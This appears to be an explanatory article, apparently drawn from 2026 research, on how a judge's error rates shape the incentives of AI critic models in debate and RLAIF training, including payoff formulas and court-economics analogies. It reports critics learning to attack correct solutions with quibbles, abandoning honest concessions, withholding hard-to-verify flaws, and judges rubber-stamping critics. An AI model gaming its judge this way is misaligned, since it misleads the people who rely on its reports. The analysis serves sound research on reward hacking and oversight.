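# How judges' false-acceptance and false-rejection rates shape what AI critics learn

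## How is a critic rewarded through a judge, and what two errors can the judge make?

An AI critic is an AI system, usually a language model, that looks for flaws in someone else's technical work, such as a proof, a program, a data analysis or a scientific paper. Developers build critics because checking all of such work takes time and expertise, while a specific complaint ("this step fails when n is zero") is often quick to check. Training a critic requires a score for each complaint it makes. Most new work has no list of known flaws to score complaints against, so the score comes from a judge, a person or another model that decides whether the complaint is valid. Judges make mistakes, and a critic trained on their decisions also learns from those mistakes.

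*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, provides a working example of this arrangement. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training a model on scores from another model. In the study, a language model acting as the proposer writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. The same model, under a different prompt, then acts as the critic and writes a critique of the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In a longer version of the game, the proposer answers with a rebuttal. A smaller, weaker model, whose weights stay fixed throughout, acts as the judge. It reads the exchange and decides whether the proposer's final answer is right.

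The team drew eight such votes each time. If six went to the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but kept them out of the reward, to imitate tasks where nobody has them. Apart from penalties for bad formatting and excess length, the critic's reward depended only on the judge's votes.

### Two kinds of objection, two kinds of error

An objection is one claim by a critic that the work contains a particular flaw. It is valid if the flaw is real and spurious if it is not, whatever the judge decides. Some papers define "valid" differently. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) calls a critique valid when a given verifier, working within a given budget, upholds it. This definition is practical when the truth can't be determined, but it means the judge can never be wrong about an objection. *DIAGPaper* (2026), which describes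 a system where a reviewer agent and an author agent argue over a paper's weaknesses, takes "valid" to mean well grounded in the paper's text, so a valid objection can still be wrong about the science.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had strong models write and criticise programs for weaker judges to assess, and used hidden tests to determine who was right. In one transcript, the judge upheld a valid objection to a program that had to build a tree with a prescribed sum of subtree sizes. The program treated only sums below n as impossible, and the critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge had accepted the program when it saw no critique, but this time it worked through a small input of its own and rejected the program.

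In another transcript the program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic named that input. The judge then drew up a table crediting the program with a special branch for n = 0, which it does not have, and endorsed the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. This is a valid objection, rejected. (The critic had also misreported the bad output as 0 instead of 4. The flaw was real, so the objection counts as valid, but a stricter scorer might disagree, and measured error rates depend on choices like this.)

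Spurious objections can look as technical as valid ones. One critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that reduces a counter, and claimed that the result didn't match the expected output. When the proposer pointed to the missing line, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A judge will reject this objection if it redoes the trace, but may well uphold it if it goes by how detailed the objection looks.

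Two numbers describe how often the judge errs. The false-acceptance rate, a, is the probability that the judge upholds an objection that is spurious. The false-rejection rate, b, is the probability that the judge rejects an objection that is valid. Suppose a critic raises 1,000 objections, of which 100 are valid, before a judge with a = 10% and b = 20%:

| | Judge upholds | Judge rejects | Total |
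|---|---|---|---|
| Valid objection | 80 (correct, 1 − b) | 20 (false rejection, b) | 100 |
| Spurious objection | 90 (false acceptance, a) | 810 (correct, 1 − a) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The judge gets 890 of the 1,000 rulings right, which sounds respectable. Yet of the 170 objections that earn the critic a reward, only 80 are valid, or 47%. If p stands for the share of objections that are valid, the share of valid ones among those the judge upholds is

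p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

With this judge, most rewards go to spurious objections whenever fewer than one objection in nine is valid. Eliminating false rejections would raise the valid share of rewards only from 47% to 53%, because the judge would accept just 20 more valid objections. Halving a would raise it to 64%. But b still matters, because 20 real flaws stay in the work and the critic gets no reward for finding them.

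Youden's index, J = 1 − a − b, combines the two rates. It is the chance that the judge upholds a valid objection minus the chance that it upholds a spurious one, here 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A judge that tosses a coin or upholds every objection has J = 0. Plain accuracy can hide this inability to tell valid objections from spurious ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, applied the index to verdicts on whole answers after a reader asked whether their results merely reflected how readily the judge said yes. In one of their settings, 60.8% of the proposer's answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have 60.8% accuracy but a J of zero.

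Both rates are averages over a particular set of objections. If a judge always recognises arithmetic slips but misses half of all subtle gaps, its overall b describes neither kind of objection. Both a and b can also change when the critic raises different objections, even if the judge stays the same.

Some judges use more grades than "upheld" and "rejected". In Rebuttal Bench, a test within *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model reads a reviewer's comments and the author's reply, then marks each concern as resolved, partially resolved, not resolved or deflected. Some replies are fluent but offer a weaker experiment than the reviewer asked for. Calculating a and b from such grades requires deciding which ones count as "upheld", and counting more of them raises a and lowers b.

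### Verdicts on the work and verdicts on the objection

Many studies define these rates by the judge's verdict on the work rather than on the objection, so "positive" means that the judge called the work correct. In the papers by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, a false positive is therefore a judge endorsing a wrong answer, which means missing a flaw. A false negative is a judge rejecting a correct answer, usually because it accepted a spurious objection.

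Elasky and colleagues report that, in the pairings where a critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers (false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points), while their rate of rejecting correct ones (false negatives) stayed roughly unchanged. These labels refer to the judge's verdict on the answer, so the drop in false positives does not mean that judges accepted fewer spurious objections.

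Other authors reverse these terms, or apply them to the critic instead of the judge. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, pair a model that writes code with an auditor that may flag it, and they call a flag on correct code a false positive. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a verifier that writes bug reports on AI-written proofs, and it calls the same kind of mistake, reporting an error where there is none, a false negative.

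| Term | Scored by the work | Scored by the objection |
|---|---|---|
| "False positive" in Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues | Judge endorses a wrong answer | Missed flaw: the judge rejected a valid objection, or the critic never raised one |
| "False negative" in the same two studies | Judge rejects a correct answer | The judge upheld a spurious objection, or invented a flaw itself |
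| "False positive" in Agarwal and colleagues | Auditor flags correct code | The critic raised a spurious objection |
| "False negative" in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* | Verifier reports an error in a sound step | The critic raised a spurious objection |

Reported error rates also differ in their denominators. Elasky and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as proposer and critic and Opus 4.5 as judge on a set of abstract logic puzzles, and they list false positives at 18.5% of all debates. Only 39.5% of the proposer's answers were wrong, so the judge endorsed about 47% of the wrong answers. The rates a and b are conditional, like the 47% figure.

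Even with the right labels and denominators, the translation is only approximate. A judge can reject correct work when no one has objected to it. In one transcript, the critic and the proposer correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them by describing a bug that the preceding line of code rules out. A judge can also reject a valid objection while following its instructions. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule only on the final answer, so a critic who finds a real gap in the reasoning behind a correct answer should lose.

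A critic can also correctly reject a piece of work but misidentify its flaw. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models or model settings check 888 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had annotated. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When the scoring also required its reasons to agree with the experts' annotations, the figure fell to 55.1%. The average drop across the eleven was 12.3 percentage points. A score based only on whether the proof is valid would count every rejection of an invalid proof as a success, including those whose reasons didn't match the annotations.

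A reward can have the same gap. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to review proofs, list the issues and give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the reward depended on how close the score came to a human expert's, so a reviewer that gave a flawed proof the right score could earn full reward while listing issues that did not exist. The team then trained a second model to rate whether the listed issues were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by that rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. But the ratings came from the second model itself, so the rise means that the reviewer got better at satisfying its judge, probably because its objections became more truthful but possibly because they became more convincing.

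### What training does with the ruling

Reinforcement learning uses the judge's rulings to change the model's behaviour. In a common form, the model produces several responses to the same task, and each response receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to do whatever the high-reward responses have in common.

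Agarwal and colleagues say an agent has an "incentive" toward a behaviour when the training signal raises the probability of that behaviour. In this sense, a critic can have an incentive to exaggerate without reasoning about rewards, wanting anything, or knowing that a judge exists.

Instructing the critic to be honest doesn't remove the incentive either. Kenton and colleagues prompted their critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by late training it rarely did. A different prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, eventually led to the same behaviour.

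That experiment is an example of debate training, a form of reinforcement learning in which a proposer and a critic compete to convince a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. The proposer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, so each gains what the other loses. The critic is meant to point out flaws the judge would otherwise miss, so that the proposer gets more reward by being right than by bluffing.

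This scheme does not aim to make the critic honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a companion post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. They accept that it may lie, because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. That seems reasonable when the critic is only a training aid, but it does not help someone who wants to use the critic itself, say to review research, and needs to know which of its objections to believe.

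A reward that depends on the judge's ruling can distort such a critic's behaviour in three ways. The critic may learn to use whatever wording or type of claim the judge tends to uphold, whether or not the objection is correct. It may submit many weak objections, since the judge accepts a fraction a of the spurious ones. Or it may fail to report a real flaw that is hard to verify, because the judge would probably reject the objection and rejected objections are penalised. Whether any of these earns more reward than honest criticism depends on the two error rates and the size of the penalty.

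## At what error rates does honest criticism pay best?

Suppose a critic finds a possible flaw in a proof and can either object or stay silent. If it objects, it earns R if the judge agrees and loses L if the judge rejects the objection. It also loses k for objecting, whatever the judge decides (through a submission fee or a penalty for length, for example). Staying silent earns nothing.

Usually the critic can't be certain that the flaw is real. Its credence, q, is the probability that the flaw is real, given everything the critic has worked out so far. The judge upholds a valid objection with probability 1 − b and a spurious one with probability a, so the overall chance of success is

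q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a = a + q(1 − a − b) = a + qJ.

This rises in a straight line from a, when there is certainly no flaw, to 1 − b, when there certainly is one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent result for automatic checkers of mathematical answers: the average reward from an unreliable checker is J times the true reward, plus a. Both results assume that a and b are the same for every objection, although a critic that can choose its wording can change them.

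### The break-even point

On average, an objection earns

(a + qJ)R − (1 − a − qJ)L − k.

This is positive when a + qJ is greater than

t = (L + k)/(R + L).

The break-even acceptance probability, t, is the chance of acceptance at which objecting earns the same expected reward as staying silent. The critic gains by objecting when its credence q is above (t − a)/J.

If the judge never errs, that cutoff is simply t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses this special case for exam questions. The 2025 paper proposes giving a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only when the model is more than t confident. A 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9 points, and a 75% threshold requires 3. (The preprint gives 2 for the 75% case, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

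With a fallible judge, honesty makes two minimum demands on the payoffs. A critic that is certain of a flaw should gain by reporting it, which requires t < 1 − b. A critic that is certain there is no flaw should lose by inventing one, which requires t > a. So t has to satisfy

a < t < 1 − b.

Such a t exists only if J is positive. At J = 0 the judge upholds real and invented flaws equally often, so any payoff that makes reporting real flaws profitable also makes inventing them profitable. If J were negative, a designer who knew it could reward rejected objections instead.

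Even when J is positive, the payoffs can put t outside the range. For the judge in the earlier example, with a = 10% and b = 20%, t must lie between 0.10 and 0.80. If there is no penalty for rejection and the submission fee is 5% of the reward, t is 0.05, and the critic gains 0.05R on average from each objection it knows to be false. With the same judge, if there is no fee but the penalty for rejection is five times the reward, t is 0.83. The critic then loses 0.2R on average when it reports a flaw it is certain of, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.

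### Where the cutoff falls, and how to move it

Within the range, the critic reports a flaw when it is certain there is one and stays silent when it is certain there is none. Most suspicions fall between these extremes, and whether the critic reports them depends on the exact value of t.

Suppose the reward and the penalty are equal and there is no fee, so t = 0.5. With a perfect judge, the critic objects whenever the flaw is more likely real than not. With a false-acceptance rate a of 10% and a false-rejection rate b of 20%, the cutoff rises to (0.5 − 0.1)/0.7, or 57%, so the critic withholds an objection that has a 55% chance of being right. With the two rates swapped, the cutoff falls to (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7, or 43%, so the critic raises some objections that are probably wrong. Youden's index J is 0.7 in both cases, so a designer can't tell from it alone which way the judge's errors will push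 the critic.

The table shows the effect for several judges, all with k = 0. In this case, t stays within the range exactly when L/R lies between a/(1 − a) and (1 − b)/b, and the fourth column gives the penalties that meet this condition.

| a | b | J | Workable penalty, as a multiple of R | Credence cutoff when L = R | L that gives a 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | any above 0 | 50% | 1.00R |
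| 10% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.11 to 4.0 | 57% | 0.82R |
| 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.25 to 9.0 | 43% | 1.22R |
| 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.67 to 1.5 | 50% | 1.00R |
| 10% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.67 | never objects | 0.33R |
| 55% | 10% | 0.35 | 1.2 to 9.0 | always objects | 2.64R |

When L = R, any equal error rates below one half leave the cutoff at 50%. Even a judge that errs 40% of the time in each direction doesn't distort the decision to speak, but it leaves much less room for error in setting the payoffs.

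The last column comes from running the formula backwards. To make the critic speak above some chosen credence c, a designer sets

t = a + cJ, and then L = (tR − k)/(1 − t).

For the judge with a = 10% and b = 20%, a 50% cutoff requires t = 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. The penalty is then (0.45/0.55)R, or about 0.82R. This judge wrongly rejects more often than it wrongly upholds, so the correction slightly lowers the penalty for rejection.

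The cutoff for reporting a flaw need not be 50%. Someone reviewing flight-control software might want to hear about any flaw with at least a 20% chance of being real, because a missed bug does far more harm than a wasted hour. With the same judge, that cutoff requires t = 0.24 and a penalty of about 0.32R.

A more general way to arrive at these numbers is to decide what an infallible judge would pay, say +1 for a valid objection and −1 for a spurious one, and then find the payments for "upheld" and "rejected" that produce those averages despite the errors. With a = 10% and b = 20%, they are about +1.57 and −1.29, and 1.29/1.57 is again 0.82. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, proved that this kind of correction works for a broad family of scoring rules. If honest reporting is the best policy when a rule scores people against the truth, it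 is still the best policy when the corrected rule scores them against an unreliable substitute, provided the designer knows the substitute's two error rates and they don't add up to 1.

The hard part is knowing the error rates, and this matters more as J falls. Suppose the designer sets the rewards for a 50% cutoff but underestimates a by five percentage points. The real cutoff falls to 46% for the judge with a = 10% and b = 20%, and to 33% for the judge with 40% errors on both sides. The corrected rewards also grow as J shrinks, because their formula divides by J, and this adds noise to training. Cai and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer an alternative that corrects the training update instead of the reward and needs only the false-rejection rate. Both of their methods improved training on mathematics problems with unreliable checkers, though the models were trained to solve the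 problems, not to criticise solutions.

Cai and colleagues also point out that a widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, can erase such corrections. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of responses from each response's reward and divides by the spread. If a group contains only upheld and rejected objections, the rescaled rewards are the same whatever the two original values were, so the correction has no effect. They avoided this by giving the algorithm their corrected values without rescaling them. For a critic, the ratio of L to R would affect the rescaled rewards only in groups that also contained some silence.

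Telling a model the penalty may not be enough to make it follow the cutoff. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that when researchers varied the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty far outweighed the possible gain, and their stated confidence hardly changed. The formula is a better guide to what training rewards. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models under a rule of this type, cautions that the rule supplies an incentive without ensuring that the model knows its own chance of being right. A critic that is right half the time when its credence is 80% will speak too often even if the payoffs are perfectly chosen.

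A critic's cutoff is also hard to change after training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that each fixed penalty corresponds to one confidence threshold. One earlier method trained a separate model for each penalty. So a critic trained to flag everything suspicious in flight software would probably raise too many objections when reviewing student essays.

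### Whether to object, and what to object to

So far the critic has had one possible objection. With several to choose from, it makes two decisions, and the payoffs affect them differently. The average earnings from an objection can be rewritten as

(a + qJ)(R + L) − L − k.

If the critic has to object to something, the −L − k term in its payoff is the same for every objection. The best objection is therefore always the one the judge is most likely to uphold, however large the penalty. As long as a and b are the same for all objections and J is positive, that is also the objection most likely to be valid. So even badly set payoffs give the critic a reason to pick its best objection, but they distort its decision about whether to object at all. This matters most when the work is correct and every available objection is spurious.

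Debate training can reward critics for attacking correct work. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward is the share of judge votes that go against the proposer. When the solution is correct, the critic earns 0 if all eight votes go to the proposer, whether it conceded or attacked. If it attacks and wins one vote in eight, it earns 0.125. In the notation above, L and k are both zero, so t is zero, and attacking correct work earns more than conceding whenever a is above zero.

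Shifting the rewards doesn't fix this. A designer could pay the critic +0.5 for winning and −0.5 for losing, which looks like a penalty, but a critic that concedes also loses and also gets −0.5. A penalty only discourages spurious objections if silence avoids it. (Strictly, a concession can earn something too, because the judge sometimes rejects a correct solution that nobody has attacked. An attack then pays if it makes that mistake more likely.)

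The critic's behaviour fits this account. It mostly stopped conceding and learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes, but they occasionally won some, which is enough to beat a concession when votes are averaged.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original debate proposal, lets the second player argue for the same answer as the first and stresses that neither has to lie. A critic that is rewarded only when the judge rejects the proposer's answer doesn't have that freedom.

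One possible fix is to treat a concession as a draw worth 0.5 to each side. Winning then brings the critic 0.5 more than conceding, and losing brings it 0.5 less, so t becomes 0.5 while the rewards still add up to 1. But the proposer now earns 0.5 when the critic accepts its work and 1 when its work survives an attack, so it might do better by writing correct solutions that look wrong. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates with draws did no better than training without a critic.

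Another option is to stop making the two rewards add up to a constant and reward the critic by the formula above. This risks what *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as collusion. If both players can gain at once, for example because each is rewarded when both answers look good, each has a reason not to expose the other. Giving the critic no reward for silence avoids the crudest version of this, since the critic doesn't gain from the proposer's success. But without a constant total, the two sides are no longer guaranteed to have opposed interests.

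A third approach is to keep the contest and try to bring *a* close to zero. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which the proposer breaks its claim into smaller claims and the critic looks for a faulty one to show a human judge. Honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. A proposer with a correct claim can always win by breaking it down honestly, so a dishonest critic gains nothing. This strong result relies on the judge getting the small claims right. If the judge found even a few sound ones faulty, a critic could again gain by attacking correct work.

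### Is checking worth the trouble?

A critic can also improve its credence before giving a criticism, by testing a suspected bug on a small input or redoing a calculation. How much it gains from these checks depends on the judge.

Suppose the critic suspects a flaw that has a 50% chance of being real, and R and L are both 1. If it objects without checking, a perfect judge upholds the objection half the time and rejects it half the time, so the critic averages zero. If it checks first and objects only when the flaw is real, it averages 0.5, which is the value of the check. If the judge instead makes each type of error 15% of the time, objecting to a confirmed flaw yields 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average, and the value of the check falls to 0.35. With 40% errors of each type, it is only 0.10. If the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 0.2 in reward, the critic checks with the first two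 judges but not the third.

In general, when the payoffs set the credence cutoff at c, a check that settles the matter is worth

J(R + L) × the smaller of q(1 − c) and (1 − q)c.

The gain is proportional to J. When a judge's errors are large but balanced, the critic still speaks at the right credence but has little reason to find out whether it is right.

Extra reasoning has a downside for a language model in training only if the reward includes a length penalty or a token limit forces a choice between checks. Even without these constraints, a low J slows learning, because the difference in reward between checked and unchecked objections is small compared with the noise in the rulings. The number of rulings needed to detect that difference grows roughly with 1/J², so a fall in J from 0.7 to 0.2 means at least a dozen times as many. Scaling up the rewards for all rulings can make a check worthwhile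 despite its downside, but it doesn't reduce the number of rulings needed, because it magnifies the noise equally.

An experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests the same difficulty. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers in the reward. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for its own correct classifications, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too unlikely to change its verdict. Either would weaken the link between the critic's accuracy and its reward, but they did not investigate the cause, and the two reward curves are not directly comparable.

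The debate reward weakens the reason to check in another way. A critic that gains by attacking correct work will object whatever a check reveals, so testing a single suspicion doesn't increase its reward. Checking helps only when it has more than one suspicion to choose from. If it has two, each 50% likely to be valid, it can test one and raise the other if the first fails. The objection it raises is then valid 75% of the time instead of 50%, which adds 0.25J to its average reward.

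### What the economics of courts adds

Economists have studied the same two errors in courts for decades. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, restate a model that Png published in 1986, in which a person decides whether to commit a crime. The crime brings a gain g, and a conviction brings a fine f. The court convicts an innocent person with probability e1 and acquits a guilty one with probability e2. Committing the crime yields g − (1 − e2)f on average, while obeying the law yields −e1f, because the court may convict the person anyway. The law deters the crime when

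f(1 − e1 − e2) > g.

The term in brackets is the court's J. If the crime brings in 100, a perfect court deters it with any fine above 100, a court with J = 0.7 needs a fine above 143, and one with J = 0.2 needs a fine above 500. In this model, people care only about average outcomes, so an extra percentage point of wrongful convictions weakens deterrence exactly as much as an extra point of wrongful acquittals.

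Png's condition also applies to a critic that must object to something and can either find a real flaw or invent one. The effort saved by inventing takes the place of the gain from crime, and R + L, the difference between winning and losing, takes the place of the fine. Finding a real flaw is the better choice if J(R + L) exceeds the effort saved. Only the sum of the two errors matters here, whereas their balance also mattered in the decision to speak. This is because the person in Png's model faces the court's errors under either choice, while a critic that is free to stay silent can avoid them. That critic's situation is closer to an effect that Kaplow and Shavell described in 1994, in which court errors discourage people from useful activities altogether.

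Rizzolli and Stanca also show that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do if people dislike risk. In two laboratory experiments, participants chose whether to steal from one another under different error rates. Both kinds of error increased stealing, and wrongful convictions increased it more. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the expected utility gain from stealing constant. This role of risk aversion matters for human bug hunters, who may well avoid a fair gamble with their income. There is less reason to expect the same caution from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which raises average reward.

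Whistleblowing is a closer match, since a whistleblower chooses whether to accuse. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model a firm that decides whether to break the law and an employee who sees what it did. The employee can report the firm or keep quiet. If the court convicts the firm, the employee receives a reward R. If it acquits, the employee pays a sanction f for a false report. With a and b as the court's rates of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, the employee reports guilty firms and leaves innocent ones alone when

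a/(1 − a) < f/R < (1 − b)/b.

This is the same range for t, written as odds, with f in place of L. Below this range the employee reports every firm, and above it the employee reports none.

The model also covers how the firm responds, which corresponds directly to the proposer's incentives. Suppose a convicted firm pays a fine of 100, with a = 10% and b = 20%. If employees report only guilty firms, breaking the law costs a firm 80 on average, and it stays honest whenever the illegal profit would be less than that. If employees report every firm, even an honest one expects to pay 10, so breaking the law costs only 70 more than obeying it. If nobody reports, nothing deters the firm. Likewise, a critic that attacks everything reduces the proposer's gain from being right, but in this example it does much less harm than a critic that never speaks.

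Buccirossi and colleagues assume that each error rate is below one half. Setting the sanction equal to the reward then always works, because t is 0.5, which falls between a and 1 − b. If the employee loses P to employer retaliation, the equivalent rule is R = f + 2P, so the reward must exceed the sanction, and by more where protection is weaker. For a critic with a submission cost of k, the rule becomes R = L + 2k.

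They also consider a second trial to protect honest accusers who lose the first. If the court acquits the firm, a separate court decides whether the employee made the accusation up, and only a conviction there leads to the sanction. If the second court errs 10% of the time in each direction and the first court is the same as before, the sanction can be anything from about 0.12 to 40 times the reward, compared with 0.11 to 4 times for a single trial. Fabrication can therefore be punished much more harshly without deterring honest accusers. The calculation assumes the two courts' errors are independent, which would be doubtful if the same language model, or two similar ones, acted as both.

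Most remedies in the model involve a trade-off. A larger reward encourages true and false reports alike, and a larger sanction discourages both. A stricter standard of proof reduces wrongful convictions but lets more guilty firms go. Only a more accurate court always helps, because it lowers both error rates and widens the range from both ends. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that reward schemes are unsuitable for countries with imprecise courts or weak protection for whistleblowers. They also note that false reports do not seem to have been a major problem in several American programmes, but those programmes operate under perjury law and an AI critic normally doesn't.

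The analogy with critics is imperfect because the employee in this model knows whether the firm is guilty. The employee's credence is always 0 or 1, so every sanction inside the range produces the same behaviour. A critic mostly has only suspicions, so it matters where in the range t falls, and R = L is only a safe starting point. The employee also doesn't have to investigate anything, so the model leaves out the effect of J on checking.

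Penalties also work differently for whistleblowers and critics. A fine can't exceed what a whistleblower owns, so Buccirossi and colleagues argue that large rewards require criminal penalties for lying. A critic's penalty is a number in a reward function, so the designer can make it as large as the formula requires. But a law can deter people who have only read it, while a penalty has no effect on a critic trained from rewards until the critic has made many spurious objections and the judge has rejected them.

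The largest difference is that both economic models treat the error rates as properties of the court that neither the accused nor the accuser can change. A critic, however, writes the argument that the judge reads, and over thousands of rulings it can learn which arguments raise a. It can also submit several objections to the same piece of work, while the employee can make only one accusation.

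## How often do judges get objections wrong, and what does a stricter judge cost?

Setting a critic's penalty by formula requires values for a and b, but few researchers have measured either directly. Most experiments record only the judge's verdict on the work, which mixes the judge's mistakes with the critic's.

### What a critic does to the judge's errors

The most detailed numbers come from debates Elasky and colleagues ran on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The puzzles come from the ARC-AGI-2 test, where a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and then produce an output grid with every cell right. A stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model, usually from the same family, judged. The critic read the proposer's answer and either agreed or objected. In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues added 721 to 745 mathematics problems for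 each set of models.

The same judges also ruled under "consultancy", where the proposer argues for its own answer and nobody criticises it. The table compares how often each judge erred under consultancy and with a critic. The published error rates are shares of all debates, and are converted here to shares of the wrong answers and of the correct answers. J here applies to verdicts on answers, and its changes are calculated from the June figures.

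| Judge and task | Endorses a wrong answer | Rejects a correct answer | Change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% | +0.28 |
| Opus 4.5, logic | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% | +0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% | +0.29 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% | +0.02 (within noise) |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% | −0.01 (within noise) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, mathematics | not published | not published | +0.13 |
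| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | not published | not published | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | not published | not published | +0.05 (within noise) |

(The conversion is rougher for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B, whose two conditions did not cover exactly the same answers.)

The critic helped in five of the eight settings, three of which have published error rates. In those three, the judges rarely rejected correct answers even without a critic, so nearly all the improvement came from endorsing fewer wrong answers. With the critic, they still endorsed between 22% and 47% of the wrong answers.

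Comparing debate with consultancy also somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because a consultancy judge has just heard a one-sided case for the answer. The researchers tested the judges on the answer alone as well. They scored verdicts by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and wrong answers and equals 1 for a perfect judge. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 with the answer alone, 0.682 after hearing the proposer argue for it, and 0.746 in a full debate, so the critic only undid the harm from the proposer's advocacy. Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.641, 0.535 and 0.690 in the same three conditions, so it judged better after a debate than with the answer alone.

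### Checking the critic or following it

In the original code and logic experiments, Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the judges that gained from those that didn't. One was that the critic had to be better than the judge, working alone, at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges didn't gain in the gpt-oss pairing, where the critic was slightly worse than the judge, or in the smaller Qwen pairing, where it was only 0.7 points better.

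The judge also had to check the critic's claim instead of summarising it. Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and marked whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. When Qwen3.5-35B reached a correct verdict on code, it had done its own work 99% of the time under consultancy and 98% with a critic. For gpt-oss-20B the rate fell from 82% to 31%, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. The critic's presence apparently led these two judges to do less checking. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. No human checked Claude's labels.

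The June update makes the checking look less effective. It reports the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that the judge classifies correctly. When the critic was wrong rather than right, recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for Qwen3.5-35B, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for Qwen3-4B. Some of this drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view much of the time, despite instructions to verify everything themselves. Apparently a judge can trace a program on an input and still adopt the critic's view.

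Another of their tests, on code, fits this reading. When they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that played the critic, the score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 with a critic. This suggests that, with a critic, the critic's ability limited the score and the judge's hardly mattered.

A judge that follows its critic rarely dismisses valid objections (a low b) but often accepts mistaken ones (a high a). The published totals aren't enough to determine either rate. With Qwen3.5-35B on code, the critic objected to a wrong answer in 19.2% of debates and approved one in 7.2%, while the judge endorsed a wrong answer in 8.7%. If the judge accepted every mistaken approval, it dismissed only 1.5 of the 19.2 points of objections, and b is about 8%. If it caught every mistaken approval, all 8.7 points came from dismissed objections,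 and b is 45%. The lower end seems likelier because the judges followed their critics closely. The logic puzzles don't help in estimating a, because the critics attacked a correct answer only once in 120 debates in one pairing and twice in 119 in the other.

### How often the critics objected to correct work

Critics fabricated objections far more often on code than on the logic puzzles. They attacked a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of debates, depending on the model, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% for correct puzzle answers. Fabricated objections made up 15% to 33% of all objections on code and 3% to 8% on logic. The valid share, p, was therefore roughly 67% to 97%, counting any objection to a wrong answer as valid. Objections are much easier for a judge to sort at these levels than at the 10% in the earlier example.

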